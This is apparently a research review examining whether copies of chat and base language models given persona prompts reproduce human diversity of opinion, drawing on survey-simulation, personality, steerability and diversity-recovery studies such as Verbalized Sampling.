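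Only one of the five pairs contained a pure base model, Llama 2, and the researchers left it out of both tasks because it gave too many invalid answers. They had prompted it with instructions that suit a chat model, including a demand for a six-digit colour code. Another omission left three complete pairs in the colour task, each with an instruction-tuned model and a preference-trained one. In two of those pairs, the models were fine-tuned separately from a shared base, so preference training isn't the only difference between them. The study is decent evidence that preference training slightly reduces the individuality left after instruction tuning, but it doesn't show how much individuality the base models had.

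The study also found that unrelated or scrambled text diversified the answers more than personas did. None of the other comparisons reports a control for this effect, so it's unclear how much of a base model's variation between personas reflects who the personas are.

### Do the differences match real people?

If base-model personas differ in meaningful ways, details about a person should help the model predict what that person does. Binz and colleagues ran the largest test of this. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They prefaced transcripts with a short interview that gave the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores, where available. They measured how the interview changed the probability the model assigned to the participant's actual responses.

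Persona details made almost no difference to either base or instruction-tuned models, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. They did not help even in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. For comparison, instruction tuning made predictions worse by an average of 0.11 standard deviations.

The null result is only limited evidence against personas. Each transcript contains everything the participant did earlier in the session, and twenty choices in a gambling task probably reveal more about someone's next choice than age and nationality do. Many of the tasks, such as judging whether a string of letters is a word, may also have little to do with a person's background. The test measures accuracy, so it can't rule out that personas changed the models' answers without making them more accurate. Still, the result weakens the idea that a few facts about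 a person are enough to make a base model behave like that person.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, got a more favourable result for base models by having models predict the ratings of groups instead of individuals. They gave 23 models texts that people had rated for politeness, intimacy or offensiveness, and recorded the probability each model assigned to every point on a five-point scale. They then added a demographic profile to the prompt and checked whether the prediction moved towards that group's ratings. On average it did for 10 of the 11 base models but only 5 of the 12 instruction-tuned ones. Occhipinti and colleagues warn that part of this difference may come from the base models' flatter predictions, because a spread-out prediction tends to score well when members of a group disagree.

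When given no demographic information, all the base models came closer to the ratings of White annotators than to those of Black annotators. The average gap was nearly twice as large as in instruction-tuned models (0.089 compared with 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1). The mixture of authors that a base model learned is skewed, and copies of that model would share the skew.

### Is the comparison fair?

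The most obvious problem is that the chat and base models were given different prompts. Grief-Albert and colleagues told their chat models to generate "the response that a person with the following attribute would give", but gave the base models only an interview to continue. A chat model could reasonably interpret the instruction as a request for the typical response, and the typical Democrat and the typical Republican are likely to seem further apart than a Democrat and a Republican drawn at random. Some of the threefold difference may therefore come from the instruction. Binz and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both kinds of model the same plain transcript. Chat models predicted people better that way than with their usual chat format, but still worse than base models. That experiment measured the accuracy of predictions, and nobody has yet used the same control to measure the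 distance between personas.

Incoherence can also make a base model look varied, because replies that wander off the subject differ from one another. Kang and colleagues built a system that allows a rough check of this effect. A base model writes several candidate replies, and a chat model picks one that fits the conversation without rewriting it. With Qwen3-14B in both roles, the Vendi score on Reddit was 6.35 for the base model alone, 5.57 after selection and 3.33 for the chat model alone. Selection removed about a quarter of the gap between the two models, and between 35% and 40% in three other collections. If the selector rejected most of the poor replies, incoherence explains less than half of the extra variety within a persona. The selector may also have rejected good but unusual replies, in which case incoherence explains even less.

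Incoherence affects the distance between personas differently. A confused answer has little to do with the persona, so it makes all the personas look more alike. If a share $s$ of answers ignores the persona, the distance between two groups shrinks to $1 - s$ times what it would otherwise be. In the study by Grief-Albert and colleagues, 13% to 21% of base-model answers were too garbled to use, and some of the rest were probably also muddled. If 30% of the usable answers ignored the persona, that alone would shrink a distance equal to the human one to the observed 0.7. The base models' personas could therefore look closer together than the human groups only because the models sometimes failed to adopt them. For the base models' true distance to be as large as the chat models', about 65% of answers would have to ignore the persona, which seems implausible.

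Sorting the answers also adds noise, because the model that sorted free-text answers into the four options agreed with a human annotator 74% of the time. Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the probabilities of the answer letters, which requires no sorting. Qwen3 base models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters again came closer to the human answers than their chat versions, but the largest base model did little better than an even spread across the options.

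Chat models are better at following instructions, and Hu and colleagues estimated that this advantage outweighs the variety that tuning removes. An operator who wants a copy to act as a tax auditor needs it to stay in that role for the whole working day. A base model may produce a more realistic range of auditors, but some will change the subject. Comparing the two on variation alone ignores this problem, and so makes base models look like better substitutes for chat models at work than they are.

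No outsider can run these comparisons on the strongest current models, because their developers don't release the base versions. The largest base models these studies compare with their chat versions have about 70 billion parameters. Grief-Albert and colleagues included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but only for estimation, where it beat every open model. Two trends within open models suggest that the gap may be growing, though neither concerns the distance between personas. Binz and colleagues found that instruction tuning worsened predictions of human behaviour by 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. In the Reddit results of Kang and colleagues, Qwen3's chat models were less varied than Qwen2.5's, while the base models of both generations scored about the same.

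## What do persona prompts change in a chat model, and what stays the same?

Persona prompts make copies of a chat model answer differently from one another, sometimes more so than the people the prompts describe. But the copies differ in fewer ways than people do, and two copies given the same description lack most of the individual differences that two people who fit it would have. Most of the evidence describes a population of copies well but can't show how much of the pattern comes from post-training, because the studies compare chat models with people and leave out base models.

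### How much of an answer the persona decides

Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from a European survey. Each persona listed 31 facts about one real person: the country, nine circumstances such as age, education and health, and 21 ratings of personal values, such as following traditions. For the real respondents and for both chat models, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts answers from these facts and tested it on people they had left out of the fitting. The table gives averages over the 15 questions, with the variance of the real answers set to 1.

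| Who answered | Variance the persona predicts | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 |

The same facts produce 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models as in people. In people, the variation these facts don't explain includes the effects of everything the list omits, such as a bad experience with a tax office, and noise from filling in a questionnaire. The models have little unexplained variation, and in GPT-5-mini about two thirds of it is variation between repeated attempts at the same prompt.

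Noise in the human answers can't plausibly explain all of the gap between people and GPT-5-mini. It would have to make up more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer.

Although the persona largely determines the model's answer, that answer seldom matches the one given by the person the persona is based on. The models' answers correlated with those of the matched individuals at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, while the regression reached 0.44 from the same facts. The models weight these facts differently from how they predict people's answers. On personal responsibility for climate change, the rating for "caring for nature" accounted for 62% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers but 25% in people's, for which country was the strongest predictor. On whether children should learn obedience, where the persona included a rating for following rules,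 the variance due to the persona was 1.2 times the total variance in people's answers. Some of this may be due to the prompt's layout, because Suchecki and Florès always put the values directly before the question.

### When the persona leaves something out

For each question, Suchecki and Florès also took 1,000 personas and deleted the three facts that had mattered most to GPT-5-mini's answers. The variance of the answers fell by about 30%, and the part the persona explained fell by almost half. The most common answer's share rose from 45% to 55%. The effect was largest for life satisfaction, where deleting income, health and main activity left only about a fifth of the variance.

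Copies of a model vary only as much as their prompts make them, and they give more similar answers when the prompts lack relevant information. A good forecaster's guesses would also vary less with less information, but real people don't become more alike when a questionnaire leaves out their income.

The two immigration questions and the one on interest in politics are exceptions to the drift. On these, the remaining facts explained more variation after the deletion than the full persona had before it. In an earlier run that removed only the most influential fact, the second most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

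### Opinions that come in packages

Copies can disagree strongly on every question and still be alike in how their opinions fit together. Suchecki and Florès measured this with the participation ratio, which estimates how many independent patterns a set of answers contains. For $k$ questions, it works out as

$$\text{PR} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between two different questions. The ratio equals $k$ if the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all move together. With 15 questions it was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Solving for the correlation gives a typical value of 0.20 for people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. A simulated person's view on one subject is therefore a much better guide to its view on the next.

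The same pattern appears in simulations of American surveys. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three chat models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents. The models' answers on unrelated subjects, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, correlated 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly as people's answers did. The simulated public resembled the minority of citizens who are politically engaged. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that only this minority has a consistent outlook and that most citizens form their opinions issue by issue.

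Party labels probably cause much of this. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance in the models' answers as in people's. With two parties, if party is the only link between two opinions, the correlation between the opinions equals the share of variance that party explains in each, so raising that share from 10% to 30% would raise the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3. The models' Democrats and Republicans were also 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as real ones, and the spread within each party was 9% to 59% smaller.

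OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of the three models, was the most extreme on every measure. However, it answered all of a persona's questions in a single reply, while the other two models received each question separately. This could have made its answers more consistent, so the result isn't good evidence that stronger models are worse.

An organisation that used ten copies like these as reviewers might see plenty of disagreement, but it would often be the same disagreement, with the same copies on each side.

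However, a political label that makes copies of a model answer differently on one kind of question may have almost no effect on another. On 131 moral scenarios, political leaning explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any of the eight models that Xiao and colleagues tested. One of those models, Qwen3-4B, gave the same answer for all 1,144 personas on 17 of the scenarios. Each persona listed 26 attributes, so politics was a small part of the prompt, and political parties may have no position on a given moral dilemma. Without human answers to the same scenarios, it's hard to say whether 0.5% is too low.

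### Distant groups, missing individuals

Xiao and colleagues compared the models with 2,058 Americans on a personality questionnaire with 44 statements. A person's 44 answers define a point in a 44-dimensional space, and the researchers used three measures of how well the simulated population fills the region where real people fall.

Coverage is the share of real people who have a simulated person at least as close to them as their close human neighbours. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, at 0.80.

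Uniformity is a measure of clustering that is about 0.5 when points are scattered at random and approaches 1 when they form clumps. People scored 0.57. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained to play literary characters, scored 0.91, and 84% of its answers were the midpoint of the scale.

Complexity estimates the number of directions in which the answers vary, based on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a line and quadruples it on a flat surface. Qwen3-4B's personas reached most regions of human personality, but their complexity was only 7.3, compared with 14.4 for people, so they varied in about half as many ways.

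The measures have to be read together. MiniMax-M2-Her, whose self-introductions were mostly noise, gave answers that varied widely (a complexity of 22.3) but resembled almost nobody's (a coverage of 0.06).

Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely closed these gaps. Some of the mismatch may come from the study's design. The personas were random combinations of attributes from many countries, so even a model that played them perfectly wouldn't reproduce a sample of Americans.

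The personas also specified whether a character was low, neutral or high in each of five personality traits. Xiao and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure how well the questionnaire scores followed these labels. They measured how far apart the high and low groups were using Cohen's $d$, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups. In the five models with a rank correlation above 0.9, $d$ was between 7.7 and 13.7. For comparison, the paper cites typical human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5.

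That comparison is too harsh, because the human figures are for groups such as men and women, who weren't selected for their personality. A fairer comparison would sort people into thirds by their score on a trait. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds differ by a $d$ of about 4.1. By that standard, the models still exaggerate, but much less than the paper suggests. The sorted people's scores would also have a rank correlation of 0.94 with their labels, as high as any model's. So a model could follow its personas faithfully without exaggerating them, although none of the five did.

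Because $d$ divides by the spread within groups, it also rises when the members of each group vary less. On a five-point scale, a gap of 3 points gives a $d$ of 13.6 if the within-group spread is 0.22, but only 4 if the spread is 0.75. A very high $d$ can mean that the groups are too far apart, that the members of each group are too similar, or both. Bang and colleagues report the two separately for parties and find both.

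Further training on role-play reduced coverage on the personality questionnaire from 0.47 in Llama-3.1-8B to 0.16 in CoSER-Llama-8B. In a second series of models, built on Qwen3-32B, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 after fine-tuning on personas and to 0.38 after reinforcement learning. Xiao and colleagues conclude that persona training narrows the population, but on the moral scenarios the effective number of answer options in use rose from 2.99 to 4.27 in the Llama pair and from 1.83 to 3.21 between the first and last Qwen models. The narrowing on the questionnaire may therefore not extend to other tasks.

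All these models had already been post-trained, and the researchers caution that "we cannot tell how much of the collapse comes from post-training". They left out base models because they expected these models to fail to follow persona instructions and so confound the comparison.

### Does a more detailed persona help?

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested whether describing each person more fully adds the individual differences that a model's answers might lack. Yao gave seven chat models 100 open-ended questions from real users and described the same 20 people at four levels of detail, from one line such as "You are an elementary school teacher" to a life story of about 150 words. A language model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured the average embedding distance between them.

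The one-line occupation gave most of the gain on most models. Adding a name, age, race and location didn't reliably help, and it made opinions less varied on three models. About 60 more words on education, income, religion and politics changed almost nothing, while the life story gave a modest further gain. Even with the life stories, the average distance was only 13.6% greater than with a prompt that had no persona. Two simpler measures, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 and asking for diverse perspectives, had negligible effects.

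Yao also recommends using more personas rather than longer ones. When the 20 personas were split into four groups of five, between 59% and 82% of the kinds of opinion in one group were absent from the others. A good part of that difference is due to chance, because even without personas, about 30% of the kinds of opinion in one half of the answers were missing from the other half, and the figure would be higher for smaller groups. The study has no human answers for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether the added variety is realistic.

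Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, make the stronger claim that copies become more alike as their personas get richer, an effect they call "persona manifold collapse". They gave models personas with two to five attributes and asked them a fixed set of questions on topics such as advertising, web design and lifestyle. For each persona, they averaged the activations in the network's last layer (the numbers from which it computes its next token), then measured the distances between these averages. Unlike the other studies in this section, theirs included base models.

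| Model | Base, 2 attributes | Base, 5 attributes | Chat, 2 attributes | Chat, 5 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-72B | 9.1 | 6.0 | 14.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 8.2 | 5.8 | 14.2 | 6.4 |

The distances between personas shrank in every model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that alignment amplifies this collapse, because the chat models lost a larger share of their distance. But personas in the chat models started further apart and ended about as far apart as those in the base models. Across all levels of detail, chat personas were further apart than base personas in 10 of 12 comparisons, so these figures don't show that post-training brings personas together. The size of the drop is also uncertain, since the paper gives both 5.9 and 9.79 for the chat version of Qwen-72B with five attributes.

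Length wasn't the cause. When the researchers described the same attributes in anything from 12 to 2,050 tokens, the distances showed no downward trend.

A more basic problem is that two personas can have similar activations and still choose different options, if the small difference between them decides the choice. In the same paper, personas built from unstable combinations, which often involved politics and income, had especially similar activations. But party labels pushed answers far apart in the surveys that Bang and colleagues simulated, though they used different models from that paper.

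Bhattacharyya and colleagues also looked at answers, testing whether the groups that disagree most among people also disagree most in the models. They found correlations between −0.37 and 0.30 across three tasks. These poor results aren't evidence that the groups had become alike, because a model that exaggerated the disagreement between every pair of groups, but ranked the pairs in the wrong order, would score just as badly. The researchers also tested only pairs of groups that disagree strongly, and leaving out the milder cases tends to weaken a correlation.

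Studies of models' answers don't support the claim that more detailed personas generally make those answers less varied. Deleting facts from GPT-5-mini's personas made its answers less varied on average. In Yao's experiment, extra detail sometimes reduced variety, but all seven models still gave more varied opinions with the longest personas than with no persona. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that extra detail often adds little because the model makes little use of it. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, for instance, 89% of the models' self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender, but only 23% mentioned its social class.

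Details help more if they bear on the question. Bang and colleagues gave each persona a level of political engagement, six randomly drawn value ratings, and remarks on specific issues, such as that it held "somewhat more conservative" views on climate policy than most people with the same politics. They also sharpened each persona's probabilities so that it answered consistently, and adjusted the totals to match published results for each party. They then measured how far the correlations between answers to different questions differed from those of real people. On one survey, the error for Qwen3.8-27B was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative at the same level of consistency and 1.10 between two samples of people. At that level of consistency, their method had the lowest error for two open models on each of three surveys.

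A control that replaced the political details with hobbies and routines had an error of 2.10, compared with 1.68 for the full method, so the content of the details mattered, not their number. But the added individuality came from the researchers' random draws, not from the model. It was also limited to the issues named in the prompt, since a remark about one issue had no effect on answers about issues the prompt didn't name.

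Random answers also weaken correlations, so this comparison has to take consistency into account. Higher temperatures, diversity instructions and life stories weakened the correlations between unrelated opinions in Qwen, but largely by adding noise. When asked the same questions again, Qwen's personas moved to the other side of the scale on 14.9% to 18.1% of them, compared with 8.1% for real people asked again ten days later.

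### What every persona shares

The bias that all personas share can be larger than the differences between them. In the European survey, GPT-5-mini's personas rated other people's fairness 1.06 human standard deviations higher than real respondents did. The personas' answers had a standard deviation of about 0.73 on the same scale, so a persona whose rating was one standard deviation below the personas' average still rated people as fairer than the average European respondent did.

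Subtracting the average shift on each of the 15 questions brought both models' answers closer to what people with the same profile would be expected to say. The squared distance fell by 44% for GPT-5-mini and 29% for Gemini, so a large part of the models' error was common to all their personas.

The two models share some of these shifts but not others. Both portrayed people as more helpful than real respondents did, more confident in their ability to take part in politics, and more supportive of redistribution. But on whether most people can be trusted, GPT-5-mini was 0.49 standard deviations too high and Gemini 0.56 too low. Their answers about immigration's effect on the country also erred in opposite directions. Adding a second company's model would correct some shared leanings and reinforce others. Suchecki and Florès note that the direction the two models share resembles the socially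 desirable answers that earlier studies have linked to preference training, though they don't claim that this training caused it.

Different personas can also react to an argument in the same way. Bang and colleagues used personas to repeat an experiment in which people read a news-style argument for government spending on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before giving their views. The arguments shifted views on the topic by an average of 0.10 standard deviations in people, 0.64 in Qwen's personas and 0.45 in Gemma's. Giving the personas individual political details reduced the effects, but they remained several times larger than in people. If personas used as reviewers react similarly, a persuasive but flawed document could sway a whole panel at once, even if the reviewers started from different positions.

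When copies of one model serve as drafter and reviewer, persona prompts are most likely to make them differ on the points the prompts address. A reviewer told to distrust cost estimates will probably challenge them more than the drafter would. But the two may well share the same judgement on privacy if neither prompt includes anything relevant to it, and both may be too trusting of other people regardless of their prompts. An operator could write a different opinion on privacy into each prompt, but would first have to know that the copies needed to differ on it.

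## Is the missing diversity lost or only hidden?

Writing a different opinion on privacy into each copy's prompt makes the copies more varied only if the model can still act on those opinions. If it can, a better prompt would bring the variety back, so the narrow answers that chat models give by default are weak evidence about copies with personas. That would undercut the second premise of the argument that copies become alike, which is that the narrowing persists even with persona prompts.

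The objection already has some support. Chat models estimate how a population divides over a question better than they reproduce that division in their own answers, so they haven't lost all knowledge of the other views. For an operator, the important question is who can turn that knowledge into varied behaviour. Sometimes a different prompt is enough, and sometimes only a developer who can retrain the model can do it. In other cases, the variety comes from whoever writes the personas, and the model only follows instructions.

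### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model to favour one view also makes it worse at expressing the opposite view on request. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite cultural values. One question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open, which sets a wish for predictability against comfort with uncertainty. The questions cover six such contrasts, and the researchers trained one version of a model towards each side of each contrast, twelve in all. They left about half of the questions out of the training, including all those on work or family.

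The study measured default behaviour, steerability and recognition. Default behaviour is the model's answer when the prompt specifies no viewpoint. For steerability, the prompt states a principle, such as putting individual autonomy first, and instructs the model to follow it whatever it would otherwise recommend. A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the matching answer under each of two opposite principles, so a model that ignores the instruction scores zero. Recognition is scored the same way, but the prompt only asks which answer fits the principle.

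The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 on questions excluded from training. A judge model rated free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral and 7 is furthest towards the trained side (for default answers) or the requested side (for steered answers).

| Llama-3.1 | Default on the trained side | Steerable | Recognised | Default, free text | Steered, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
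| After fine-tuning towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 6.09 | 5.85 |
| After further training on recognition | 90% | 95% | 94% | 5.44 | 6.63 |

Fine-tuning towards one side almost eliminated steerability on multiple-choice questions. The model chose the trained side whichever principle the prompt stated. The effect was just as strong on work and family questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Google's Gemma-4 showed the same trends.

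The model kept much more of its ability to argue either side in free text than in multiple choice. The steered score in the table averages requests for the trained side, which the model followed as well as before, and requests for the opposite side, where the score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The model still argued for the view it had been trained against, but its answers were about half as far from neutral as before. Most copies in an organisation write prose, so the free-text result is probably the better guide to how well they would play an assigned role. The multiple-choice result is more relevant to a reviewer that has to end with "accept" or "reject".

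Preference training gave more mixed results. With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the model's default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every level of training pressure. Steerability stayed above 80% at the weakest pressure ($\beta = 0.5$) but fell below 25% at the strongest ($\beta = 20$). So a model can have a nearly fixed default and still take the other side on request, as the objection requires. But the strongest setting is within the range that developers reportedly use.

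RLHF on Llama-3.1 also shifted the default and reduced steerability, more quickly under stronger pressure. The free-text results don't fit this pattern. At $\beta = 10$ the default had hardly moved, with 57% of multiple-choice answers on the trained side, yet the steered free-text score dropped to 4.31. At $\beta = 1{,}000$ the default reached 92%, but the steered score was higher, at 5.38. If favouring one side destroyed steerability, the steered score should have been lower at $\beta = 1{,}000$ than at $\beta = 10$. The judge also flagged nearly a third of the free-text answers at $\beta = 10$ as malformed, so some of the loss may be general damage from the training.

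Dierking and colleagues designed the training to be one-sided and say it does not represent how developers train deployed models. Commercial post-training mixes many objectives and usually includes practice at following system prompts. The "before" models were also not all base models, since GPT-4.1 mini had already been through OpenAI's post-training. The experiment shows that training can destroy a model's steerability along with its default behavior, but not how much of this has happened to any chat model now in use.

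### Unable or unwilling?

A model that fails to take the opposite side might be unable to identify that side's answer, or it might identify it and still give its own. Dierking and colleagues favour the first explanation, because recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. They then trained the one-sided models only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both sides. Steerability returned to 95%, while most of the default remained (last row of the table). The recovery took few updates and extended to work and family questions.

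A replication with opinion polls complicates this explanation. The researchers took survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views, and trained the model towards one group. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't have caused the loss of steerability in this case. In the main experiment, the untrained model could follow principles on 88% of questions but recognise the right answers to only 76%, so recognition as measured isn't strictly necessary for steering.

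Another reading is that fine-tuning taught the model to pick the trained side whenever it saw two such options, whatever the prompt asked. A model choosing at random would get both halves of a recognition question right 25% of the time. This model did so only 11% of the time, which suggests that it mostly gave the same answer to both. Such a habit would also explain why the model could still argue for the other side in prose, where there were no options to pick from. On this reading, training on recognition works because it makes the model attend to the stated principle again. The recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that this may account for part of the recovery.

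Both readings imply that the training left most of the ability intact, but that an ordinary instruction can't bring it out. An operator who can only write prompts would see little difference between this and a real loss.

### Variety that a prompt brings back

The best-known attempt to recover variety by prompting is *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). The user asks the model for several answers at once, usually five, each with a probability, and can request only unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%. The method requires no retraining or access to the model's internals.

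The idea is that a narrowed model gives the most typical response to each prompt, and that what is typical depends on the kind of prompt. The typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, while a request for five jokes with their probabilities typically gets a varied list. When asked for an American state, models kept naming California and Texas. When Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet was asked for states with probabilities, its figures closely matched how often each state appears in a large pretraining corpus.

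Zhang and colleagues trace the narrowing to "typicality bias", a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. They model the reward as the true quality of an answer plus a bonus, $\alpha$ times the logarithm of the answer's probability in the starting model. With $\beta$ as the training pressure, the optimum of preference training becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha\beta}\, e^{\beta r_{\text{true}}(x, y)}$$

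The bonus makes training favour whichever of two equally good answers was already more common, as a lower sampling temperature would. If $\alpha\beta = 5$, a 60/40 split becomes 92/8. Because $\pi_0$ depends on the prompt, training under this formula would also push each persona towards its most typical answer, which is one way stereotypes can arise.

To check that the bias exists, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which base model was used to measure predictability. Equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and clear prose is often predictable, so part of this effect may be a preference for clear writing. The estimate also uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula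 uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so the estimate supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

The method's results limit how much of the missing diversity typicality bias can explain. Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of Tulu 3 continue poems and measured the average embedding distance between the continuations.

| Model and prompt | Variety | Share of the base model's |
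|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning, ordinary prompt | 20.8% | 46% |
| After DPO, ordinary prompt | 10.8% | 24% |
| After DPO, Verbalized Sampling | about 30% | 67% |

About 70% of the loss occurred before DPO, the stage that trains the model on comparisons between answers. Typicality bias could explain that earlier loss only if it also shaped the fine-tuning examples.

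The paper reports that Verbalized Sampling recovers 66.8% of the base model's diversity, but that includes the 24% an ordinary prompt already gave, so the method recovered a bit more than half of what post-training had removed. That is still a large effect, and it came from rewording the request. On poems, stories and jokes, across a range of commercial and open models, variety rose to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompts, and the more capable models gained more. Human raters also judged the outputs more varied.

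In Verbalized Sampling, asking for several answers may matter more than asking for their probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 under an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the model listed five jokes and 3.01 with Verbalized Sampling. For poems the probabilities helped more, with scores of 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) had models list up to 100 answers to simple questions. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% with GPT-4o and 92.4% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the original Verbalized Sampling prompt covered 77.6% and 89.3%.

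Copies at work answer separately, so they need variety between lists, not just within one. Zhang and colleagues collected 30 outputs per topic in lists of five, so only about 14% of the pairs they compared came from the same list. That is too few to explain why the average distance nearly tripled on Tulu 3, so outputs from different lists must also have differed more. An operator could therefore make copies differ more than they do now by asking each one for five answers and having software pick one.

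Zhang and colleagues tried something similar with personas. They had one model play people who were being asked to give money to Save the Children, while another model tried to persuade them. Each simulated person had the persona of a real participant from an earlier study. At every turn, the model playing the person proposed several replies and software selected one. The resulting donations were closer to the real ones than those produced with ordinary prompts. With GPT-4.1, they were as close as those from a smaller model fine-tuned on the human conversations. The simulated people also resisted and changed their minds more often. The comparison pools everyone's donations, so it can't show whether the personas differed more from one another or each persona's donations varied more at random.

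Most of the gain from Verbalized Sampling is probably randomness. If a copy playing a farmer lists one answer in favour of a tariff at 60% and another against it at 40%, software that draws from the list restores the spread of opinion among farmers. But the software draws again on the next question, so no copy becomes a farmer who reliably opposes tariffs. The method raises variation within a persona and has no obvious way to create stable individuals. For a reviewer, reading the list would be more useful than drawing from it. If one of five listed verdicts is that a cost estimate is wrong, with a probability of 20%, someone should check the estimate.

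So prompting weakens the second premise, at least for variation within a persona. But ordinary persona prompts don't ask for a list, and the people they simulate are still far more repetitive in chat models than in base models. Even prompts designed to increase variety leave a gap. In the story experiments by Springer and colleagues, having the model brainstorm ideas first did not close it.

### Variety that only retraining brings back

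Springer and colleagues argue that a model learns from fine-tuning examples both how to write a good response and what responses tend to be about. The second effect is unwanted because the examples cover far fewer subjects and plots than the pretraining text. In their experiments, models that fitted the fine-tuning data better produced less varied outputs, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

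Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the two lessons. During pretraining, each document starts with a short annotation that lists features such as its topic, type of text and main characters, so the model learns to produce a wide range of annotations. The fine-tuning examples have annotations too, but the developer excludes those tokens from the training objective. The model learns how to respond given an annotation, while the way it chooses annotations stays roughly the same as after pretraining. When someone uses the model, it first generates an annotation and then writes a response to match.

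Models trained this way lost as little as a sixth of the variety that models lost with ordinary fine-tuning. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model closed about 85% of the gap in variety to its base model. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning mostly narrows the choice of what to write about, and that good responses don't require this narrowing. But the method starts in pretraining, so nobody can apply it to an existing chat model. The results also don't cover personas.

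In *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), Sorensen, Newman and colleagues address steerability more directly. They built a collection of more than 40 datasets in which the model has to work out from examples in the prompt what kind of answer should come next. In some tasks, the examples are one person's earlier judgements and the model has to predict that person's next one. They found that released instruction-tuned models are worse at using the examples in this way than their pretrained versions. This is evidence that models people use have lost steerability, and the one-sided experiments could not provide such evidence.

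Training on the collection avoided the loss. On tasks from sources not used in training, the tuned models gave the correct answer a higher probability than the pretrained models did in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in 3 comparisons, declined in 2 and tied in 10. On free text, the tuned models matched the pretrained ones in 28 comparisons, did better in 4 and worse in 1. Their probabilities were also the best calibrated in 9 of 15 cases. When a model is well calibrated, answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Ordinary instruction tuning had made calibration worse in all 10 Gemma and Qwen comparisons.

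These tests give the model examples of a person's answers, whereas an operator usually writes an instruction such as "You are a sceptical auditor". Sorensen (2025) notes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that pretrained models are easier to steer but less usable because they follow instructions poorly. A chat model could therefore be worse than its base model at imitating a particular auditor when given that auditor's past reports, but better at following a one-line description of an auditor.

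Dierking and colleagues also tried to prevent a narrow default during preference training. In their method, stance-distribution matching, the developer sets a target for how often each view should appear, and a judge model's ratings are used to train the model towards it. In a small test, the model moved closer to its target on one value contrast while a reward pushed it to one side of another, raising that side from 43% to 97% of answers. But the target applies to all relevant questions together, so a model could meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of them and always taking the other on the rest. Every copy would then give the same answer to any particular question.

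### Variety that the persona's author supplies

*Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) left the model unchanged and improved the personas. Its generator is a program that takes a setting, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, and a list of traits on which the people should differ. The program uses a language model to sketch each person, placing them at different points along those traits, then expands each sketch into a full persona. An automated search called AlphaEvolve rewrote the program over 500 rounds, keeping versions whose personas gave more widely spread answers to questionnaires. The chat version of Google's Gemma 3 27B wrote and played all the personas.

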